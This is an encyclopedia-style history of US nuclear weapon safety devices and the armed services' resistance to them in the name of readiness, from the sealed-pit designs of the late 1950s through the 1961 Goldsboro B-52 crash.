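# Resistance to nuclear weapon safety devices in the name of readiness

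## How a nuclear weapon is armed and what keeps it from going off

Nuclear weapon safety devices are switches, locks and deliberately fragile parts that prevent accidental nuclear explosions and unauthorized use. The United States began installing them in large numbers in the late 1950s, when a change in weapon design made an accidental nuclear explosion conceivable in peacetime. From then until 1990, parts of the US armed forces opposed, delayed or bypassed some of these devices. They mainly argued that the devices would reduce readiness by slowing the response to an attack or making weapons fail when the country needed them. Cost, disputes over jurisdiction and professional pride also contributed to the resistance.

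Engineers call the problem behind these disputes "always/never". According to *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate in any other setting or for any other reason. "Surety" is the official term for safety, security and use control. Curry's (2010) film history *Always/Never* covers both the search for safety devices and the military resistance to them. Sandia National Laboratories produced the film about its own work on the non-nuclear parts of American weapons.

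### Core and capsule

A nuclear explosion needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, packed closely enough to sustain a runaway chain reaction. Most weapons achieve this by implosion. A core of this material, too small at ordinary density to sustain the reaction, sits inside a sphere of high explosive. Detonators spaced around the outside fire at the same instant, and the blast squeezes the core from every side until it is dense enough for the reaction to run away. The timing has to be nearly perfect. If a fire or a crash sets off the explosive at one spot, the uneven blast will probably scatter the core before much of it reacts. Designers later adopted a requirement called one-point safety, under which such a detonation must not produce a significant nuclear yield. It would still spread plutonium dust.

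In peacetime, the first implosion bombs posed little risk of an accidental nuclear explosion because the core was not in them. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's history by an engineer who spent three decades on weapon safety, custodians kept the core apart from the bomb, in later models as a separate capsule. On a strike mission, a crewman inserted it after take-off, which took about half an hour. Until then, Stevens wrote, control was "absolute, not probabilistic", except against someone who deliberately set out to defeat it, and that person would first have had to get the core from a civilian official. Technicians also had to charge the batteries before a mission, and once charged, the batteries lasted less than a month. The services accepted these delays because they expected long warning of an attack.

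Designers moved away from this arrangement in steps. First, a mechanism inside the bomb took over inserting the capsule. Designers then developed the sealed-pit weapon, which leaves the factory with its core permanently inside the high explosive. The first of these, a warhead for an Air Force air-defence missile, went into production in January 1957. Stevens says the main attraction was efficiency, since the sealed design got more out of scarce fissile material. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, adds that it needed much less maintenance and suited the services' alert requirements better. New thermal batteries could be stored indefinitely because their dry chemicals stayed inert until an electrical pulse heated them. Engineers nicknamed the resulting weapon the "wooden bomb" because it needed about as little care in storage as a plank.

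A wooden bomb contains everything it needs for a nuclear explosion throughout its service life. Earlier bombs relied for safety on keeping the nuclear core apart from the rest of the weapon, whereas a wooden bomb relies on keeping its firing circuit open.

### The arming chain of a bomb

A conventional bomb usually has a gap between the fuse and the main charge, so a faulty fuse doesn't set off the charge. American nuclear weapons instead interrupt the electrical supply. Stevens compared the two methods to plumbing: a plumber can leave two lengths of pipe unconnected until water is needed, or connect them and shut a valve. The wartime designers at Los Alamos chose electrical detonators, which led to the second method. A sealed-pit bomb of the late 1950s had several such interruptions in a row, roughly as follows, though the order of the middle steps varied.

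1. A crew member selects "armed" on a control box in the cockpit. On the standard box of the period this took two simple switch movements. From 1959 the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range strike force, also had a second switch, mounted apart from the first, for a second crew member to throw.
2. The signal, 28 volts of direct current, runs a small motor in the bomb's ready/safe switch, which turns from "safe" to "armed" and closes its part of the circuit.
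3. The crew releases the bomb, and the release starts the sequence inside it.
4. Timers or pressure-sensitive switches hold the next part of the circuit open until the bomb has fallen clear. Their first purpose was to protect the aircrew from an early explosion.
5. Thermal batteries supply the power, one at low voltage for the arming and fuzing circuits and one at high voltage for the firing set.
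6. The firing set stores the high-voltage charge and releases it all at once when the fuze, the part that picks the moment of detonation, gives the signal.
7. The surge bursts fine wires in the detonators, which set off the high explosive at all its points together.

Each break in the chain blocks only the energy that has to pass through it. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, sorted possible accidents by how the energy enters. In a front-door accident, the weapon's own power source and firing set work as designed but at the wrong time. In a side-door accident, electricity from some other source reaches the detonators. In a back-door accident, heat or shock sets off the explosive directly. A ready/safe switch protects against front-door accidents but does little to prevent the other two kinds. If a crash pulls a bomb from its aircraft much as a real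 release would, several of the later switches also close by themselves.

Even people who knew the circuits well could fire the detonators by mistake. As an Army officer in 1952 or 1953, Stevens watched a training exercise in which a technician saw an odd reading on his tester and concluded that battery power had reached the circuit too early. He pulled out the arming plug to make the weapon safe, which fired the detonators. The explosive in the training weapon was inert, but Stevens judged that in a real weapon the blast would have killed everyone in the storage bunker, including the crew.

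### Accident and unauthorised use

The measures described so far guard against accidents and come under safety. Use control covers measures against a different danger, that someone inside or outside the forces deliberately sets off a weapon without authority. A switch that blocks stray current does not stop a person who knows which wires to power. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group studying a new missile warhead wrote in its proceedings that anyone who knew the circuits and had "a handful of equipment, a little time, and the intent" could get past the warhead's safeguards, as with every other warhead the group had examined. For protection the group pointed to guards and fences. The coded lock, later named the permissive action link (PAL), came a few years afterwards and blocks arming until someone enters the right code.

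A safety switch and a coded lock are both open switches in the arming line, but Sandia kept them separate from the beginning, with no shared parts and different departments developing them. Stevens's explanation is that the two should close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as practicable, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a wartime target, because an accident can happen at any time before that. A coded lock should close as soon as practicable after the proper order arrives, because the force cannot act on the order until it does. If a single device did both jobs, closing it early would remove the weapon's protection against accidents for the rest of the alert and the flight, while closing it late would mean the crew learned only near the target whether the code had worked.

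A safety switch that closes by itself in flight adds no delay on the ground, and the readiness objection to it is that it might fail to close. A coded lock may also take time to open, and it can't be opened unless a message gets through.

### Who owned the weapons and who could change them

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the weapons under civilian control. A five-member Atomic Energy Commission developed, built and kept them. Two of its laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, designed the nuclear explosive, and Sandia designed most of the electrical system around it. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the Commission and the funding for weapons research. The armed services stated what they needed, trained the crews and flew the aircraft. The heads of the services, together called the Joint Chiefs of Staff, represented them jointly.

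According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the services pressed almost at once for custody of the weapons, meaning legal and physical possession. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the committee that linked the services to the Commission, wrote that the forces could be ready to use the bombs at all times only if they held the complete weapons. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the weapons too complicated for the military to maintain. General Kenneth Nichols replied the next spring that men who would use a weapon in battle had to have handled, assembled and repaired it. Custody passed to the Defense Department in stages, and by 1959 it held all the weapons at the services' dispersed storage sites. The services had used readiness as an argument against civilian custody for ten years before the weapons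 had many safety switches.

No agency could change a weapon alone. The Commission's laboratories could design a new switch and its factories could make kits to retrofit weapons already in service, but military crews installed the kits and the services bought whatever went into the aircraft. Stevens noted that Sandia had no formal charter giving it authority over arming and safety design. For example, Sandia judged that the standard cockpit control box made arming too easy and designed a replacement, but the services at first declined to fund it. Stevens attributed this to the differing priorities of safety advocates in the Commission and procurement and readiness staffs in the Pentagon, so the dispute involved cost as well as response time. SAC's bombers received the new box in 1958, shortly after they went on alert.

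Sandia's managers were also under pressure. In the mid-1950s Del Olson, the engineer responsible for a high-voltage safety switch, had to explain its production problems to a Sandia vice-president, who made clear that the delivery schedule would not slip. Stevens took this to mean that some loss of safety was acceptable to keep the schedule. Olson's group fixed the fault in time.

In June 1960 a Defense Department directive, written jointly with the Commission, required safety studies of every nuclear weapon system and presidential approval of the safety rules for each. Its stated goal was the maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements". Stevens reports that people in the programme read this as a tilt towards safety, but a commander could as easily stress the operational requirements. The presidential order that Donnell quoted in 2011 still contained the same qualification.

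### Alert, and why minutes mattered

Hydrogen bombs, long-range bombers and a missile programme gave the Soviet Union the means to strike American air bases by surprise. A bomber caught on the ground would be lost along with its bombs, so Strategic Air Command (SAC) began keeping part of its force on ground alert, with weapons loaded and crews close by, to get it into the air before an attack could land. The aim was take-off within 15 minutes. SAC's official history of the practice, *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), dates the first trials to November 1956 and regular operations to 1 October 1957. The share of SAC's bombers and tankers on alert rose from 11 per cent in 1957 to 20 per cent in 1959, a third in 1960 and half in July 1961, after President Kennedy raised the target.

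In this posture, called quick reaction alert, aircraft or missiles stand armed and crewed, ready to launch within minutes. Airborne alert keeps bombers flying with nuclear weapons aboard so that a strike on their base can't destroy them. In a 1959 test, one wing kept five B-52s in the air around the clock for four months, with each crew flying 24 hours at a time. Missiles joined the alert force in October 1959.

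Alert also kept loaded weapons near fuel, engines and tired people for far more hours. Some early alert bombers carried capsule bombs with the capsule already in the insertion mechanism, which removed much of the safety margin that separation had provided. Stevens writes that the Commission, which was responsible for the design, learned of this only when the heat-emitting capsules began to cause reliability problems.

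### The services' case

General Thomas Power, who took over SAC in July 1957, told its members that November that the alert force was the only way to be sure that some of the command would survive even a massive surprise attack. He called it "the very backbone of our deterrent posture". The case against added devices starts from the same concern. Deterrence depends on Soviet planners believing that retaliation will come whatever they do, and a device that adds a step, waits for a message or can jam weakens that belief. It could also stop a weapon from working when it is needed, and a hidden fault in a common switch could disable every weapon that carries it. Stevens records an early mechanical safety mechanism on a Navy warhead whose sliding parts grew too stiff in storage for the motor that drove them, an error the Navy was slow to forgive. Use control added the worry that a code from higher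 authority would have to travel over links that an attacker would try to cut. Power liked to say that "without communications, all I command is my desk". The Department of Defense custody history acknowledges the conflict, calling quick reaction "not by any means compatible" with the requirements for safety.

How much a safety device reduces a weapon's reliability is partly a matter of arithmetic. Designers make a weapon more reliable by duplicating parts side by side, so that either one will do. Some early weapons used spring-driven timers from household ovens, which failed often enough to need a spare. To prevent accidental detonation, designers put switches in a row, so that all of them must close before the weapon can fire. If three independent switches each have one chance in a thousand of closing wrongly, the chance that all three do so is one in a billion. But all three must also close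 when the order is real, and if each fails to do so once in a thousand times, together they make the weapon fail about three times in a thousand. Stevens gives the reliability goal adopted in the early 1950s as one dud in a hundred, so these switches would have used up about a third of the allowance. The services' objection on reliability was therefore strongest where a switch was new and its failure rate was still unknown.

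The "never" half was much harder to prove than the "always" half. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Showing with 50 per cent confidence that *p* is below one in a hundred therefore takes 69 tests without a failure. For one in a thousand it takes about 700, the figure Brewer gives for a single safety subsystem under a single set of conditions, and for one in a million it takes nearly 700,000. A service could measure how many duds and how much delay a switch caused, but Sandia could not show by testing alone how much risk the switch removed.

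The accident record did not settle the matter either. Donnell counted 32 accidents in which high explosive detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped, and none produced even a partial nuclear yield. By the same formula, 32 accidents without a yield show only that the chance per accident is below about two per cent, and several of the early accidents involved bombs with no capsule in place.

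Some of the pressure for safety came from within the military services, not just from the laboratories. For years the Navy's own safety staff insisted that its nuclear weapons have a removable part, which the local commander could hold until the moment of use. This requirement ended for the warheads on the Navy's long-range missiles because the delay of putting the part back had become, in Stevens's word, "intolerable".

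## The first safety requirements for sealed-pit weapons, 1957 to 1968

In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion from a sealed-pit weapon was a "negligible factor", because four separate control mechanisms had to operate before one could occur. Their papers included the record of a conversation in which President Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had reassured the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about weapon safety. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, neither American knew then that a new weapon design was coming into the arsenal. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that their assurances did not cover the new design. He wrote that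 if the high explosive in a sealed-pit weapon detonated in a crash, plutonium would scatter beyond the area endangered by the blast, so people might have to evacuate and the contamination would have to be cleaned up.

The Joint Chiefs were considering an accidental nuclear explosion, while Strauss was concerned about an accidental detonation of the high explosive alone. The four control mechanisms made a nuclear explosion unlikely by keeping the firing circuit open, but a fire or an impact could set off the high explosive without the circuit. In August an officer briefing Eisenhower said that, with proper controls, the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero", a point Strauss had not disputed.

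The government addressed the plutonium hazard by limiting how much could be stored in one place. A working group of radiation and weapons-effects specialists from the Commission and the military calculated the limit on the assumption that an accident would happen. Using results from test detonations and from animals exposed to the dust, they estimated the dose to a person at a typical fence line, 600 metres away, if the explosive in a whole group of weapons went off at once. They then limited the plutonium in each group of weapons so that the dose to the lungs would be about 15 rem. The joint board above them adopted the limit in mid-1958. Stevens notes that neither Los Alamos nor Livermore chose to take part in the working group. The rule reduced the services' storage space somewhat but did not change the weapons.

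A military board had already examined the weapons themselves. It was formed after Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force and a former president of Sandia, became concerned in early 1957 about the sealed-pit warhead of an air-defence missile. The board's officers, under a Navy captain, William Klee, reviewed the designs of 14 sealed-pit projects in about six weeks and made 18 recommendations, some of which called for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs. Some people at Sandia complained of "nit-picking" and "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratories spent a year on the problem and sent the Commission a programme of corrections.

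### One-point safety

Once a weapon's explosive goes off, no switch can prevent a nuclear yield. Whether one occurs depends on the shape and quantity of the fissile material and on the explosive around it. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a Los Alamos account, traces this problem to the boosted weapon, first tested in 1955. Boosting adds a little deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to the core. Their fusion releases a burst of neutrons that makes much more of the core fission. Boosted weapons could be smaller and lighter, but keeping the core and the explosive apart by mechanical means became much harder and sometimes impossible.

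The computers and physical models of the 1950s could not predict how a sealed-pit weapon would behave if its explosive went off at one point, so designers had to set it off that way in tests and measure the nuclear yield. A safe design gave essentially no yield, while an unsafe one might give the equivalent of tons of high explosive. More than a third of the 29 tests that Los Alamos made on boosted designs from 1955 to 1957 were safety tests. The last American test series before the voluntary suspension of 31 October 1958 was almost entirely about one-point safety, and it only partly succeeded.

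In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, went back over the data and reported that a design's safety seemed to depend on exactly where the explosion started, so a weapon that had passed a test at one point might fail at another. This put in doubt the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. Thorn and Westervelt describe the military's response as immediate. Production of some types stopped, and crews had to handle the weapons under severe restrictions.

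Los Alamos could redesign the weapons or fit them with a mechanical obstruction. Its designers disliked obstructions and could not use them in some important weapons. A redesign needed nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out. In August 1959 the laboratory proposed a third option, hydronuclear experiments. Each series would begin with a device containing so little fissile material that no nuclear reaction could occur. The team would set off the explosive at one point, add a little more fissile material to the next device and fire again. They would stop when their instruments detected a chain reaction that multiplied neutrons but could not yet sustain itself. The results would let them estimate what the real weapon would do with its full load.

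Eisenhower approved the plan on the understanding that no experiment would release more energy than a pound of high explosive, and the government held that such an experiment was not a weapon test. The first shot took place underground at Los Alamos on 12 January 1960. By 1 April the team had answered the most urgent questions without any shot releasing more than the energy of about a thousandth of a pound. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments in all, the largest of which released the energy of four-tenths of a pound, and Livermore carried out a smaller number in Nevada.

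The experiments could show that a design was unsafe and what a safe version would look like, but not whether the safe version would still give its full yield. Los Alamos happened to have tested a safer version of the first weapon at full yield before the moratorium, so the Commission could change production and refit the weapons already made. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the refit the chance of a significant nuclear explosion in the 1966 crash at Palomares, Spain, would have been more than a thousand times greater. Another weapon, not yet in production, had no such tested version and had to wait until well after full testing resumed in late 1961.

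### Who delayed the standard

One-point safety does not fit well with the usual account of nuclear safety, in which the military services held it back. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, an overview by the Sandia engineer Weaver, describes safety improvements that routinely waited years, even decades, for military approval and money from Congress. Thorn and Westervelt describe one-point safety as hindered instead by the poor state of the physics and the testing moratorium. Both men worked for Los Alamos and concluded that a country relying on nuclear weapons takes a serious risk when it stops testing. They therefore had reason to stress the moratorium, but no such reason to credit the military with a quick response.

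The written standard stayed loose for several more years. A requirement of February 1963 allowed a nuclear yield equal to at most four pounds of high explosive if the explosive went off by any means other than the normal firing signals. It gave no probability. Stevens reports that most people took the requirement to mean one chance in a million of exceeding the limit, but that the figure for one particular point on a weapon turned out to be about one in a thousand. The defence of that figure was that an accident would rarely start the detonation at exactly that point. If the chance of that was also about one in a thousand, the combined risk was

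1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The second number in this product is very hard to know. If crashes or fires started the detonation at the weak point one time in ten, the combined risk would be one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the requirement. Stevens cites this as an example of a basic weakness in this kind of risk analysis, which tends to neglect how errors in the estimates combine.

The Defense Department settled the question in April 1968, through the committee that linked it to the Commission. It required that if the explosive detonated at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million. Designers could no longer factor in how unlikely an accident was to detonate the explosive at its most dangerous point. That spring the department also issued its first general numerical limits on accidental detonation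 through the electrical system. Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia weapon designer who later led a long campaign to refit older weapons, called the one-point requirements from 1958 to 1968 "dealer's choice".

The services deserve some of the blame for that decade because they wrote the requirements for each weapon and could have asked for a numerical standard much earlier. But the laboratories decided, weapon by weapon, what counted as safe enough, and defence officials imposed the stricter reading. Neither Stevens nor Thorn and Westervelt record a service arguing that one-point safety would harm readiness. It added no step to a launch and no part that could jam, unless designers achieved it with a mechanical device.

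### Playing percentages

Quarles also started the first broad study of weapon safety. By then Deputy Secretary of Defense, he asked the Commission in July 1957 to look for ways to make nuclear weapons safer. Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, wrote most of the resulting report, which the three weapons laboratories issued jointly in February 1959.

Carlson accepted that weapons ready for immediate use could not be absolutely safe. Safety, he wrote, was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", and designers had to give up some of it, uncomfortable as that was, to have "useful" weapons. In this he agreed with General Power of SAC, who wrote in the same month of finding "a point of balance" between safety and quick reaction. But Carlson also argued that an accident would itself damage readiness. A nuclear explosion on friendly soil could provoke "public and diplomatic reactions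 leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness" or, worse, be mistaken for the start of a surprise attack. By this argument, even a commander who cared only about readiness should have wanted safer weapons, particularly as the growing number of weapons made an accident more likely.

Nobody had agreed on what percentages were acceptable. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project (AFSWP), the joint military organisation for nuclear weapons, had tried to set limits on premature detonation by comparing the requirements for recent weapons. AFSWP circulated *A Study on Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* only to stimulate discussion, with a notice that the command had not approved its conclusions. Weaver describes another Defense Department study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a ceiling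 of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. A further study estimated a one in ten million chance that a given weapon in storage would go off during its lifetime. For weapons loaded on aircraft, the estimated chance of an accidental explosion over a decade was far higher, at one in five with a hydrogen bomb and a certainty with an atomic bomb.

These estimates had little evidence behind them. Carlson wanted to study past accidents but had trouble getting the data from the services. He put the risk of a spontaneous detonation, without human error, at one in a hundred million. He worried more about mistakes by crews, an "overzealous" officer and what he called "impulsive or psychotic actions". His remedies included a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm, and a bomb sealed against tampering. He also recommended that the Pentagon adopt a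 single safety policy covering every kind of hazard.

Carlson concluded that improving the weapons' electrical systems was the most promising way to make them safer. Livermore preferred a mechanical safety device in the nuclear part of the weapon, and the laboratories took about a year to agree on the report. Carlson resigned from Sandia, frustrated by his dealings with Livermore. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), the sequel to his survey, kept the aim of a "satisfactory balance" between peacetime safety and operational use. By then the laboratories were studying a force in which maximum-readiness weapons were widely deployed.

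### The "goofproofers"

Work on one of the electrical improvements, the environmental sensing device, was already under way. This is a switch that closes only under conditions met in real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a RAND memorandum, had called for more of these devices. Sandia first used them in a missile warhead after the Air Force safety study of January 1958 found that a person with a little equipment could set off the new ballistic missile warhead.

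The warhead's designers had left out a safety switch, reasoning that the warhead was inert until the missile sent it two independent 28-volt signals in flight. But someone could also connect power to the warhead on the ground. Peurifoy added two motion-sensing switches, one in each channel of an arming line, and Sandia promised the Air Force conversion kits by August 1959. Sandia mainly worried about mistakes by friendly troops before the warhead was installed. John Foster, later the director of Livermore, had seen a technician at a military site probing a warhead's connector with a meter, apparently to run an unauthorised test.

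The Army objected to Sandia's switches, which were to close as the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. The Army's Picatinny Arsenal designed the adaption kit, which joined the warhead to the missile and controlled its arming. Captain Samuel Skemp, the Army's project officer for the Jupiter missile, argued that the switches could interfere with the kit at the critical moment and would add little safety. Weaver presents this as a dispute about reliability. Stevens adds that Picatinny also saw the switches as competition, because its kit sensed the missile's trajectory too.

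Sandia's engineers had no time to argue in the rush to build missiles after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. They reversed the switches so that they closed during launch, well before re-entry, and renamed them from trajectory sensing to environmental sensing devices. The Air Force's safety group endorsed the devices. The Army never accepted that it needed them, though in the early 1960s it used locked caps over the warhead connectors of some missiles already in the field. The caps protected the weapons on the ground without adding a switch to the arming circuit.

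In May 1959 Stevens took over coordinating a multimillion-dollar programme to put such safety devices into all the warheads going to Europe. Sandia changed designs still in development or production and sent kits for military crews to install in weapons already deployed. The devices were nicknamed "goofproofers" because they protected against errors by the people who handled the weapons. The name offended the Air Force, and a mid-level Sandia manager was bluntly told that the service had no "goof off" personnel.

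Sandia's own designers were unhappy too. Many resented an order from management about the inside of their weapons. Some were uncomfortable explaining to their military contacts why a weapon they had already designed needed a safety correction. When Stevens compared their circuit diagrams, he found that the project groups disagreed about where the new switch belonged in the arming circuit, and some groups were inconsistent from one missile to the next. In his account, the objections on both sides were about professional pride. He does not report the Air Force saying that the devices would slow its response.

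There was a real technical risk, however. To save money and effort, Sandia decided to use one switch, the MC-1107, for most of the stockpile, so a fault in it could have affected most of the weapons that used it. The switch responded to the change of speed in a launch by means of air flowing past a piston as it moved in a small cylinder. Manufacturers had to hold the piston's diameter to within about 20 millionths of an inch. Problems in testing led Sandia to set up a special task group, and Stevens recalls a good deal of manoeuvring to avoid blame. He credits a commercial supplier with saving the project by adapting a metallic coating that controlled friction.

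### The Polaris warhead

Friction did defeat the mechanism mentioned earlier, in the Navy's W47 warhead for the Polaris missile. Livermore had chosen mechanical safing, in which an obstruction physically prevents a nuclear explosion until a motor removes it during arming. If the motor fails, the obstruction stays in place and the warhead is a dud. The device therefore had to work in the situation the services worried about.

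Stevens does not give the warhead's designation, but says that a Livermore physicist designed the mechanism in a hurry and Sandia's engineers at Livermore arranged its production. They tested it in ordinary air, but the sealed warhead contained no oxygen, and without oxygen the sliding metal surfaces grew too stiff for the spring-wound motor. A stronger electric motor would have needed more power from the missile, and Sandia's engineers had failed to negotiate for it with the Navy. People handling the warheads would not have noticed the problem, which was found only in routine tests of weapons taken from the stockpile.

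In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser writes that by the mid-1960s there was almost no confidence that the W47 warhead would work. Livermore spent four years trying to repair the safety mechanism and failed, and every W47 had to be withdrawn. Polaris submarines were meant to survive a surprise attack and guarantee retaliation, so the safety device had weakened the part of the force that deterrence most depended on. Better testing in a sealed, oxygen-free container could have exposed the fault before production, and a different mechanism might have avoided it. But the Navy had accepted the device on the laboratories' assurance that it worked, and its officers had good reason to ask harder questions about the next one.

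## The Goldsboro bomber crash of 1961

On 24 January 1961, a Strategic Air Command B-52 broke up over North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it near Goldsboro. Neither produced a nuclear yield, but one went through almost its whole arming sequence as it fell. Even people who agree on what happened inside that bomb disagree about how close it came to exploding.

### The flight

The most detailed first-hand account is *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961), by an engineer whom Sandia sent to the site that day, along with specialists from Los Alamos, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force. According to the report, the aircraft was on airborne alert over the Atlantic and the East Coast. It carried two Mark 39 Mod 2 bombs, each with a yield of about 3.8 megatons, a few hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Safety rules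 approved by Air Force headquarters and the Commission required the crew to keep the bomb rack locked, the cockpit arming controls sealed at "safe" and the safing pins in place in the bombs.

While the B-52 was refuelling in flight, the tanker's crew saw fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The pilot reported this to his base, Seymour Johnson, which told him to stay over the ocean and burn off the surplus fuel. The leak then worsened, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The pilot still had full control, so the base called him in to land. Standard practice was to first simulate a landing at about 10,000 feet to check that the aircraft still handled properly. During the simulated landing, the aircraft apparently lost all or part of a wing, and the pilot lost control.

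Five of the eight men aboard survived. WTKR's *Newly declassified report details how two nuclear bombs nearly detonated* (2014) quotes the co-pilot, Major Richard Rardin, who remembered seeing three or four other parachutes against the glow of the wreckage. The survivors said both bombs were still aboard when they jumped and that all the switches were at "safe".

Some accounts claim that the bombs had no nuclear cores. A summary in *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* describes them as "without nuclear capsule", but according to a note on the same page, they were most likely sealed-pit weapons, which had no capsule to leave out. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) thinks that readers who believed the core was missing had confused Goldsboro with the 1958 loss of a different bomb near Savannah, Georgia.

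### What happened inside the two bombs

On a real mission, a crew member would first pull the safing pins from the bomb with a lanyard, a cord that ran forward to the crew compartment. The pins held a set of arming rods in place. When the bomb dropped, the aircraft pulled out the rods, which set off a Bisch generator, a small device that produces an electrical pulse. The fall triggered the remaining arming steps, and a crush switch sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground.

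The pins at Goldsboro came out without anyone pulling them. In a 1987 Sandia safety review quoted by Wellerstein, R. N. Brodie explained that a pin would come out only if something pulled it horizontally. The lanyard did this when the bomb bay twisted and tore apart. The pin holes in the first bomb were undamaged, so Bickelman concluded that the pins had come out much as they would have in normal use.

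The table gives his findings for each bomb.

| Step or part | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage thermal battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Pressure-sensitive switch | Contacts closed | Not listed |
| Timer | Ran its full cycle | Stopped by the impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage thermal battery | Fired | Did not fire |
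| High-voltage safing switch | At "safe" | Not listed |
| Low-voltage arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", contacts never closed in that position |
| Tritium for boosting | Stayed in its reservoir | Stayed in its reservoir |

Weapon 1 landed by parachute and stood upright with its nose 18 inches into sandy soil. A bomb disposal team cut the tube between the tritium reservoir and the core, then took the weapon apart. Bickelman wrote that once the pins were out, the weapon had gone through "a normal sequence of events" until the arm/safe switch stopped it. He did not explain why the high-voltage safing switch had also stayed at "safe". He did not credit that switch with preventing an explosion, which would make sense if it could operate only after the arm/safe switch had closed.

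Weapon 2 fell freely and buried itself. Its timer gives a rough idea of the height at which the rods came out, since an object falling from rest covers about ½ × 32 × 12², or 2,300 feet, in 12 seconds. Bickelman estimated 2,000 to 3,000 feet but warned that the bomb's speed at that moment was unknown. The bomb hit the ground before the timer could finish, so the high-voltage battery never received its signal. Even with its arm/safe switch closed, this bomb would not have had the power to fire.

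When the recovery team dug out the switch from weapon 2, its indicator pointed to "arm". Examination showed that the impact had turned the indicator and separated the switch's rotating parts from its contacts, so the switch had never completed the circuit. The National Security Archive at first presented weapon 2 as the closer call, but corrected this after hearing from the journalist Eric Schlosser. The finding was still worrying because it showed that a blow could turn part of the mechanism without any electrical signal.

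Accounts also differ on whether the high explosive in weapon 2 went off. The first people on the scene found a crater nine feet across and assumed that it had. Brodie's review still recorded an explosion 26 years later. But Bickelman reported that the recovery team found the bomb's parts together in the hole, including the primary (the fission stage, which contains the high explosive), at a depth of about 20 feet. An explosion would have destroyed the primary, so his account is more convincing. The team never recovered the secondary, the fusion stage, which contained enriched uranium. The Air Force bought an easement on the land, and Donnell notes that digging there requires permission.

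### The cockpit box and the bomb's own switch

Several accounts name the wrong switch as the one that prevented the explosion. The National Security Archive credited the "T-249 Arm/Safe switch" and repeated the mistake in a later posting, National Security Archive (2022). The T-249 was the control box in the aircraft, but the switch that stayed open in weapon 1 was the MC-772, which was part of the bomb.

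Bickelman treated the T-249 separately from the MC-772, listing it as aircraft equipment along with the T-380, the second switch that SAC had added for a second crew member. Both the T-249 and the T-380 were in a part of the aircraft that burned badly. Investigators found pieces of T-249 boxes but could not tell from them how the crew had set the controls. Bickelman assumed that the controls had been at "safe" because the bombs were, but he could examine the MC-772 from weapon 1 directly.

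The two switches protected against different things. The cockpit controls sent the 28-volt arming signal down a cable to the MC-772, and sealing them at "safe" stopped the crew from sending it by accident. Sealing them could not stop current from entering the cable further along. Weaver explains that loose wires or a short circuit in a damaged aircraft could put enough voltage on the line to close the MC-772. The dangerous period at Goldsboro was therefore the break-up, while damaged wiring still connected the bombs to the aircraft. After a bomb had separated, the cockpit controls could no longer affect it.

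### Near miss, or a safety system that worked

In the earliest official assessment, Bickelman reported that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner" and described the arm/safe switch as "the primary safing device". The assessment was based on a direct examination of the parts within days of the crash, but it was Sandia's judgement of its own components, measured against what they were designed to do. The Air Force told the public there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion and, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*, kept secret how close the accident had come to causing one.

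In a second, less reassuring Sandia analysis from February 1961, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland concluded that the break-up had started the fuzing sequence in both bombs. They were worried enough about the lanyards to recommend a quick change to every bomb of that family on airborne alert.

Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapon safety department, went much further in an October 1969 memo titled *Goldsboro Revisited, or How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb*. He corrected some errors in a popular account of the accident, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed with its main point, that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Jones concluded, as quoted by KVPR (2013) and others, that the Mark 39 Mod 2 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role in the B-52".

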